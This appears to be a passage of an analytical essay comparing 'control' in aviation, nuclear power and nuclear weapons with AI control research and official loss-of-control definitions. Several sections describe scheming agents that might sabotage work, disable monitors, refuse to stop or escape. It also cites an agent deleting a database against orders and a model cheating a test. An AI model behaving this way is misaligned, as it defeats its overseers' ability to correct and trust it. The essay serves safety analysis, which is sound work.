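This gives 0 at the stall warning and 1 at the maximum operating speed. For the two control envelopes, the method adds the change expected over the next second to the current angle. An aircraft pitched up 10 degrees, with its pitch increasing by 5 degrees a second, is therefore treated as pitched up 15 degrees. Comparing this figure with the pilot's input shows whether the aircraft is moving with the controls or against them.

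Wilborn and Foster offered a good working definition of loss of control based on the number of envelopes an aircraft exceeds. A normal manoeuvre, even an aggressive one, usually exceeds no more than one envelope. Two is borderline, and three or more counts as loss of control. Pilots' judgements don't always match this definition. Macedo and colleagues had six test pilots fly four failure scenarios in a simulator and rate how hard the aircraft was to handle. The ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of envelopes exceeded, and the two methods often disagreed about which events involved a real control problem. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an aircraft can be under control by the envelope count but seem out of control to its pilot, or the reverse.

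The envelope count describes what an aircraft has done, whereas AI control concerns what a model could do.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from the plane's recorders. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections.

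The co-pilot who was flying took over and raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots can usually end a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

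BEA found that the control surfaces always moved as the pilots' inputs required and that the engines always responded. The initial fault was brief, with the displayed speed wrong for 29 seconds on the left-hand side and at most 61 seconds on the right. But the pilots never understood that they were in a stall, so they did not make the inputs that could have ended it. BEA describes a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

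The stall warning was misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

BEA's figures also illustrate why Wilborn and Foster used several envelopes. The wing's angle to the oncoming air exceeded 35 degrees, far beyond the angle that triggers a stall warning. Yet the bank reached only about 40 degrees and the final pitch was 16 degrees up, both within the limits for unusual attitude. Someone watching only the attitude could have thought it was normal while the aircraft was falling.

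BEA, which does not assign blame, traced the accident to more than the two co-pilots. For example, they had never practised manual flying at high altitude, and no display clearly showed that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. A lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of manslaughter and, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), held them "solely and entirely responsible". Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor flaws. Both companies said they would appeal, Airbus in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), issued on the day of the verdict.

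The crash is relevant to AI control because control evaluations assume that staff will respond to alarms as they did in the test. The safety planning for the A330 similarly assumed that a surprised crew would keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that if the crew can't keep the aircraft steady, the rest of the plan fails. An AI company could likewise have a working off switch and a loud alarm but nobody who understands what the alarm means. Unlike the ice, a scheming model could also wait until the most experienced person had left the room.

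### Handing over control and losing the link

Two pilots with duplicate controls need to know which of them is flying, as an instructor explains in *You have the flight controls*, written for the pilots' association AOPA. *Positive transfer of controls* recommends a three-step spoken exchange for flight training, and the 2008 guide gives the words. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first phrase. Each should also look to check that the other has the controls.

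In the cockpit, "control" means authority to steer, and pilots lose it when both think they have it or neither does. On Air France 447, the pilot in the left seat took over about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot in the right seat took control back almost immediately. BEA found that neither made the proper callout. Two minutes later, both were moving their side-sticks at the same time.

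The exchange works because both pilots want the handover to succeed. It doesn't protect against a pilot who says "You have the flight controls" but keeps hold of them. A company that lets its coding agent work overnight and takes the work back in the morning also needs a clear handover, but it can't treat the agent's acknowledgement as proof that the agent has stopped.

A drone's pilot steers it remotely over a radio or satellite link. FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013), a notice from the US aviation regulator, points out that this makes the link much more important than it is with a pilot on board. ICAO adopted its first volume of standards for such links, *Annex 10, Volume VI*, in 2021, to apply from 26 November 2026.

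A pilot who loses the link to a drone can no longer steer it, but the drone may still be safe. In the FAA's glossary, which 123ATC's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces, a drone with a lost link performs a "predictable or planned maneuver", such as flying home. The procedure in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure* requires ending the flight if the pilot can't re-establish the link. The dangerous case is a "fly-away", which Law Insider's *Fly-away definition* describes as a lost link in which the drone also stops following its programmed procedure. CAST/ICAO count a lost link as loss of control in flight only if it leads to a hazardous deviation and wasn't directly caused by a component failure.

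A drone's lost-link procedure is closer to AI control than a cockpit handover is, because it has to work when nobody is steering. A company could have its coding agent stop whenever the monitors go offline. But the drone carries out the procedure itself, and a scheming agent might refuse to stop, so the company would need to stop it from outside, for instance by cutting off its permissions.

### Controlling a chain reaction

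Reactor operators control the rate of a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and usually two or three new neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Power falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the power is steady and the reactor is "critical", which is its normal working state. Operators adjust k mainly with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

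If each generation of neutrons lasts ℓ seconds, the power after t seconds is:

P(t) = P(0) × k^(t/ℓ)

With k at 1.001, an excess of only 0.1%, the result depends enormously on ℓ:

| Length of a generation | Generations in a second | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | About 1% |
| 0.0001 seconds | 10,000 | About 22,000-fold |

Operators and motor-driven rods can cope with the first case but not the second. Most neutrons behave as in the second case, because they emerge at once and can cause another split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, from the decay of fragments of the split nuclei, after an average delay of about 13 seconds. The average generation is therefore much longer:

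0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds

These few delayed neutrons make the reactor controllable, as long as the chain reaction depends on them. If the excess rises above about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and power can surge faster than any rod can move. The table is also idealised, because in a real reactor a sudden excess of 0.1% would raise the power by nearly a fifth before the slow growth began.

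Operators lose control when the power rises and they can't bring it back down, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Boiling in the cooling water increased k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, which produced more heat and more boiling. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase k in part of the core as the rods went in, so the emergency shutdown probably made the surge worse.

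Stopping the chain reaction doesn't always prevent a meltdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the control rods went in as designed after the earthquake, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. The tsunami then disabled the cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted. Reactor designers therefore also plan how to remove heat, and how to confine radioactive material if the other measures fail.

Confinement is the part of reactor safety most like AI control. A containment building is supposed to hold whatever the reactor releases, just as AI safeguards are supposed to contain whatever the model does. But engineers can calculate the pressure and heat the building must withstand, and steam doesn't seek out weak points, as an AI model could. Nuclear plants also guard against saboteurs, including employees, but they treat this as security, not as control of the reactor.

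The role of delayed neutrons in reactor control has a rough parallel in AI oversight. Whether people can control a fast process depends on how quickly it changes compared with how quickly they can respond. Delayed neutrons slow changes in a reactor's power enough for operators to respond. A company running thousands of AI agents has to create its own delay, for example by holding irreversible actions until someone has reviewed them.

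### Lost and stolen radioactive sources

Hospitals, mines and factories use small sealed sources of radiation for jobs such as treating cancer or measuring the density of ore. "Control" of these sources means custody. The licence holder must know where each one is and keep unauthorised people away from it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues note in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) that "loss of control" in the nuclear sector can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing source.

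In 1987 two scavengers took a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and broke it open. People passed around the glowing blue powder, and four of them died. In January 2023 a caesium capsule smaller than a fingernail fell off a truck in Western Australia. Nobody noticed for about two weeks. Searchers then found it beside the truck's route, which was about 1,400 kilometres long. There were no known injuries, but the owner had lost control of the capsule as soon as it fell.

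Custody rules for radioactive sources account for adversaries, since a thief might want a source for its scrap value or for a weapon that spreads radioactive material. But the source itself is passive and can't open its container or influence its guards.

The nearest equivalent in an AI company is protecting a model's weights from theft. A company could count its radioactive sources and find one missing, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a count wouldn't reveal the theft. Defences against thieves also don't limit what the coding agent can do with its own access.

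### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are supposed to work whenever the proper authority orders their use, and never at any other time. Specialists call this the "always/never" problem. Positive control ensures that an authorised order gets through and is carried out, and negative control prevents any use without one. The meanings of these terms have shifted even within this field. The US Air Force once used "positive control" for a rule under which bombers flew towards their targets but turned back unless they received an explicit order to continue. Under the later definitions, that rule is mostly negative control.

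Preventing unauthorised launches conflicts with ensuring that authorised ones succeed, because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. If a launch has to pass five independent checks, and each accepts a valid order 99% of the time, the order gets through only about 95% of the time. Removing checks improves that figure but makes misuse easier.

Part of the "never" side concerns accidents. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. The impact scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Designers had arranged the explosives so that an accidental detonation was very unlikely to set off a nuclear one.

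Nuclear weapons need a different safeguard against people who want to use them without permission. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe, and visiting members of Congress were alarmed to find some of them on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American soldier. An ally could have seized such a weapon, or an American officer could have used it without orders. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks are built into the weapon and keep it from working until someone enters a code that its guards don't normally have.

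Military services didn't always welcome the locks. For decades the crews of American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside, because the navy feared that in a war the code might not reach them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks on those missiles gave almost no protection. An AI company under pressure to work faster could weaken its safeguards in much the same way.

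### Whether negative control is the closest relative

Of the uses of "control" in aviation and nuclear work, negative control has the most in common with AI control. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon is meant to hold even if an officer with authorised access is determined to fire it. A claim of negative control also concerns a specified harm, unauthorised use, and is about what someone could do rather than what they have done. None of the other uses has all these features. A containment building limits harm but involves no adversary, and custody rules are mostly meant to keep outsiders away.

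The always/never problem also resembles AI control's need for both safety and usefulness. However, a nuclear weapon's owner keeps it mainly to deter an attack, and a locked warhead can do this for 30 years without anyone entering the code. Using the weapon is a single, rare and unmistakable act, which a code can guard very well. A coding agent is useful only while it is working, and it may take thousands of actions a day, any of which could contain sabotage.

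The roles also differ. In the nuclear case, the dangerous object is passive and the possible adversary is a person, whereas an AI agent is both the dangerous object and the possible adversary. An officer who wants to defeat the lock on a warhead faces hardware that other people built, but a coding agent may be helping to write the software that is supposed to restrain it. Most of the harms in AI control also have no counterpart to the launch code. A president can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, but a company's authorisation would not make it acceptable for its model to escape.

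Besides using locks, nuclear forces screen and monitor the people who handle the weapons and require a second person for sensitive tasks. These insider-threat practices match AI control more closely than the locks do, because they deal with people who need broad access to do their jobs. Of the meanings of "control" in these two industries, negative control is therefore the closest to the AI control sense, but it is not the best source of methods for supervising a coding agent, because its locks suit only the few irreversible actions that a company would block in advance.

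### How officials could misread "controlled"

An aviation or nuclear official who heard a company's coding agent called "controlled" in AI control's sense would probably assume the word meant what it means in their own field.

| Official | Likely wrong inference | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Air accident investigator | The agent is doing what its operators intend | It often ignores instructions, but can't cause a listed harm |
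| Flight instructor | A particular person is directing it | It works unattended all night |
| Drone regulator | It will follow a set plan if it loses contact | It would do something unplanned, within its restrictions |
| Reactor operator | Its output is steady and easy to adjust | Its work is erratic |
| Radiation inspector | The company can account for every copy | A thief has copied the weights |
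| Nuclear weapons officer | It will carry out valid orders and can't be misused | It refuses some tasks, and an employee can misuse it |

A nuclear weapons officer would correctly assume that AI control safeguards are meant to hold against a determined insider, but would also expect them to cover human misuse. They may stop an employee who orders the agent to do something harmful, but a company needs separate evidence that they do.

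The investigator's mistake could cause the most trouble because it is the easiest to make. Most people expect a controlled machine to go where its operator steers it. A government department might therefore buy a "controlled" agent to process benefit claims and assume that its decisions would be reliable, although the developer had tested only whether the agent could steal data or disable its monitors. Wrong decisions could harm thousands of people even if the agent did neither.

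## Which meaning laws and official statements use

In official texts on AI, "control" usually appears in the phrase "loss of control". AI control researchers would say that a company has lost control of its coding agent once the agent can cause one of the listed harms. Official definitions set a different threshold, and they differ on who should have control, over what, against which dangers, and when it counts as lost.

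### Four official texts on loss of control

The European Union's definition is probably the most important in practice. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI, describes loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

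The word "or" leaves the EU definition open to two readings. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, a company has lost control of a model that it can switch off but can't reliably direct. If people have to lose all three, a working off switch is enough to keep a model under control. The first reading seems more sensible, since a model that nobody can shut down is a problem even if it currently follows instructions. But that reading makes the definition very broad, because no current model follows instructions every time.

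The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control much more narrowly. In its 2025 edition, control is lost when AI systems operate outside "anyone's control" and there is "no clear path to regaining" it, and the 2026 edition keeps both conditions. The theft of a model would not count by itself, because the thief controls the stolen copy even though the developer no longer does.

The 2025 edition also described passive and active routes to loss of control. In the passive case, as the House of Lords Library summarises it, people stop exercising appropriate oversight, while in the active case AI systems undermine human control. AI control research deals almost entirely with the active case. A company's managers could lose control passively by approving whatever their AI recommended, even if the model did nothing to undermine them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues describe a similarly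 wide range of concerns, from a model that rapidly copies itself out of a company to a gradual loss of human power.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law does not define "loss of control". A company that lost track of a model for a month would not have to report this as a loss of control if nobody was hurt, although it might have to report it as another kind of incident.

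Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the same month. It would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control. The first six are an AI system acting against its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, changing its safety constraints without permission, exceeding its intended scope, pursuing different goals, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh is any other unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity". On the most natural reading, only the seventh requires harm. Taken literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that replied in French after its operator had told it to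 use English.

| Text | Who has control | Over what | Against what | What counts as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | "Humans" | A model | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar causes | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down |
| International AI Safety Report | Anyone at all | One or more AI systems | AI undermining control, or people giving it up | Nobody has control and there is no clear way back |
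| Senate Bill 53 | Mainly the developer | An advanced model | Not specified | Not defined, and reportable only after death or injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | An AI system | Not specified | Any of seven kinds of misbehaviour |

### Comparing the definitions on specific cases

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research apply the EU definition and the Report's to the agent that deleted a company's live database against instructions. They conclude that the deletion counts as loss of control under the EU definition, because the company could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the Report's, because regaining control was simple. They make the same argument about a model that cheats on a test to get a higher score.

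The next table applies all four texts to the deleted database and three other cases. The EU entries rest on the assumption that losing one of the three abilities is enough to meet the EU definition. The last column gives the AI control verdict.

| Case | EU Code | Report | Senate Bill 53 | Hawley–Blumenthal | Controlled in AI control's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database against orders | Loss | No loss | Not reportable | Loss | No, if deletion was a listed harm |
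| A scheming agent whose safeguards hold | Probably loss | No loss | Not reportable | Loss | Yes |
| A well-meaning model with every password | No loss | No loss | Not reportable | No loss | No |
| An escaped model that nobody can stop | Loss | Loss | Reportable if someone is hurt | Loss | No |

The four texts agree with AI control only about the escaped model, and Senate Bill 53 does so only if there is an injury. They differ most on the well-meaning model, which is uncontrolled in AI control's sense. No official definition treats it as a loss of control, because people can still direct it and it hasn't done anything wrong. The official definitions mostly concern what people can still do or what the AI has done, whereas AI control concerns what the AI could do.

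The scheming agent is the opposite case. Its developers can't reliably direct it, because it would sabotage their work if it could, but their safeguards prevent the listed harms. A company could therefore have to treat a model as a loss-of-control risk under the EU Code even though the model is "controlled" by the standards of AI control.

### Apollo's search for a common definition

Stix and colleagues first looked for a usable definition in the AI literature and found that existing ones differ. Some require an AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some refer to losing oversight instead of control, and only some imply that people can't easily recover.

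Stix and colleagues then reviewed other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found no definition that would transfer to AI. In cybersecurity, "loss of control" can mean unauthorised access to personal data. In the car industry it can mean that a vehicle turns away from the driver's intended path, and in pharmaceuticals it can mean that an infection spreads uncontrollably. They point out that these industries have not had to account for a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

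This seems right for definitions of *loss*. The insider-threat and negative-control traditions are a closer match for control itself, but "negative control" describes a working safeguard and doesn't specify how bad things have to get before people have lost control of an AI.

The Apollo team found no common definition, so they tried to work out what researchers meant. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were specific enough for a cost estimate. They divided loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

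The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. This comes from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The team put each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 million scores 41, the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so the 38 points between the boundary and the maximum represent a nearly 400,000-fold increase in losses.

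The team meant to measure severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop) separately, but the scenarios had too little detail to estimate persistence on its own, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a brief disaster from a smaller problem that lasts for years. They acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure, and the boundaries are meant only as rough guides.

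Even so, the degrees are useful to officials. Calling every disobedient chatbot a loss of control would be "crying wolf", as Stix and colleagues put it, and could make people sceptical of the more serious risk. If officials reserved the phrase for irreversible disasters, they might miss the early warnings. With degrees, the deleted database can count as a deviation and prompt an investigation without anyone treating it as a catastrophe.

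### The security meaning under other names

The idea behind AI control appears in European and Californian rules, but outside their passages on loss of control. In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, "insider threats" include hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to a company's sensitive resources. Its examples include disgruntled employees and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. An appendix commits companies to protecting themselves against theft or sabotage by models. American insider-threat policy still refers mostly to people.

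The drafters use "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", explaining that the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They did not take similar care with "control", which refers in the same chapter to humans' control over a model, a company's influence over an outside evaluator, and a model's ability to operate physical machines.

The EU's incident-reporting rules avoid much of this problem because they depend on what happened, not on whether anyone had lost control. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to property. If the deleted database was valuable enough, the company would have to report the deletion under the last of these rules, however it interpreted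 "loss of control".

Senate Bill 53 similarly requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their "controls or monitoring", if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. "Controls" means the same here as in security standards. This provision is the closest in the four texts to AI control, because the model is the adversary and the duty to report doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt. But it applies only after a model has tried to subvert the controls, whereas a control evaluation is done beforehand.

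### Engineering definitions and security techniques

Some official and expert documents combine the engineering and security meanings. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines "control" as managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances or uncertainties, often in a feedback loop. This is feedback control, in which disturbances have no aims of their own. But the same chapter also lists techniques, including "AI control", for AI systems that "may actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms".

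The word "control" therefore refers to both the whole chapter and one small part of it. In 2025 the chapter also included research on how society could adapt to disruption from AI. The 2026 edition moved that research into a separate part but kept the engineering definition.

The two meanings also lead to different expectations of what is possible. The 2025 edition cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which it takes to mean that safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as the system it controls. That would be discouraging for AI control, which often relies on weaker models to watch stronger ones. But the law requires the most complexity when the aim is to steer everything a system does. A vault door can be far simpler than the AI model behind it because it only has to keep the model in. Preventing a short list of harms should also take less complexity than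 steering, although how much less depends on how many ways the model could cause them.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to interpret. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness. "AI control systems" could mean safeguards against an untrustworthy model, feedback controllers that keep a model's behaviour near a target, or controllers that use AI to fly a drone. The plan argues that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, which suggests that the phrase refers to steering a model's behaviour. The adversary in adversarial robustness is usually an outsider feeding a model misleading inputs, not the model itself. The wording doesn't settle which meaning is intended, but funding for red-team tests of untrusted models would suggest that the US government is using the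 security meaning.

Google DeepMind has used almost the same phrase for safeguards. Shah and Flynn write that the company's "AI control system" grants permissions to agents. They compare the system to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can take the wheel or hit the brakes. They also compare untrusted agents to a rogue employee.

These comparisons suggest different dangers. A learner driver doesn't want to crash, can't easily hide the road from the instructor and has no reason to disconnect the second brake pedal. A rogue employee might intend harm, hide it from supervisors and disable the safeguards. The driving comparison fits the mistakes and overeagerness that the company's monitors have mostly found, but not the threat the safeguards are designed for. It also fits braking better than taking the wheel, because a monitor can block a dangerous action, but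 few people could take over the work of thousands of agents at once.

### Two political statements on one day

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham described this to a parliamentary committee as "control at every level" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

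That guardrail combines alignment, monitoring and the power to intervene. AI control would contribute to the monitoring and intervention, but it can't make AI do what people want. The other three guardrails cover openness about risks, independent checks, and making AI a force for good that stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Keeping AI away from bad actors is also a form of control, but of people's access to the technology.

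Burnham says "humans" should have control, but he adds that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. A company whose safeguards worked perfectly would have its models under control without giving any elected government a say in them.

Burnham emphasised the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction. He quoted a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them". The concern here is the speed of development more than any particular model. Safeguards that work on one model may fail on a model released a month later, and a company won't know they have failed if it can't test them quickly enough.

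On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which they signed, gives human control as the reason for the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen over time if confidence in safety methods grew and people became more capable.

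Altman and Brockman want people to control "the future", which is much broader than a model. People could lose control of the future to a handful of companies whose models were all obedient. They also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, argued that alignment is sufficient for control. AI control researchers would agree with Altman and Brockman that an aligned model can be uncontrolled, but their reason is that nothing would stop the model if it turned out to be misaligned.

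The proposal is relevant to AI control in practice. Redwood Research expects its methods to fail against sufficiently powerful models, so a limit on capability could keep models within the range where safeguards still work. The limit would have to be based on the skills a model needs to defeat its safeguards, and general intelligence may not track those skills closely enough.

### Documented and likely confusion

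A headline about Burnham's speech changed the meaning of his warning. He had warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control". The IT Pro headline the next day was "AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns". The article itself (Woollacott, 2026) quotes his sentence accurately, but someone who saw only the headline would think he was predicting that AI in everyday use would escape human direction. Human control over how a model is built is separate from control over how it operates. A company could automate all of a model's development and then run the model under strict safeguards, and many agents that people built already work for hours with nobody watching.

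The deleted database is also well documented, but as a disagreement between definitions. It doesn't show that anyone misunderstood one.

Other confusion is likely, though the only evidence for it is the wording. Suppose a company gives a European regulator a control evaluation as evidence about loss of control. If disabling the off switch was one of the harms in the test, the result supports the claim that people can shut the model down, but provides almost no evidence that they can "reliably direct" it. A regulator who assumed "control" meant the same thing in both documents might accept the test as covering the whole definition. The company could avoid this by stating which of the three abilities each piece of evidence supports.

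Translation could cause similar problems. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency notes that "control" is a stronger word in English than *contrôle* is in French or *control* is in Spanish. In English safety writing, it usually includes correcting whatever a check finds, whereas the French and Spanish words can refer to the check alone. English also has this weaker sense, as in "passport control".

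The English version of the EU's AI Act uses "human oversight" where the French version uses *contrôle humain*. A French official could therefore take a literal translation of "AI control" to mean inspecting AI systems, and miss that it also means restraining them. "Loss of control" is less of a problem because *perte de contrôle*, like the English phrase, can describe a car skidding off the road.

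The official text of the Code of Practice exists only in English, while the AI Act has equal legal force in all the EU's official languages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offers AI-generated translations of the Code. French has a stronger word, *maîtrise*, which people already use for keeping risks in check. But it also means mastery, so it might suggest that a company can steer its model, which AI control doesn't guarantee.
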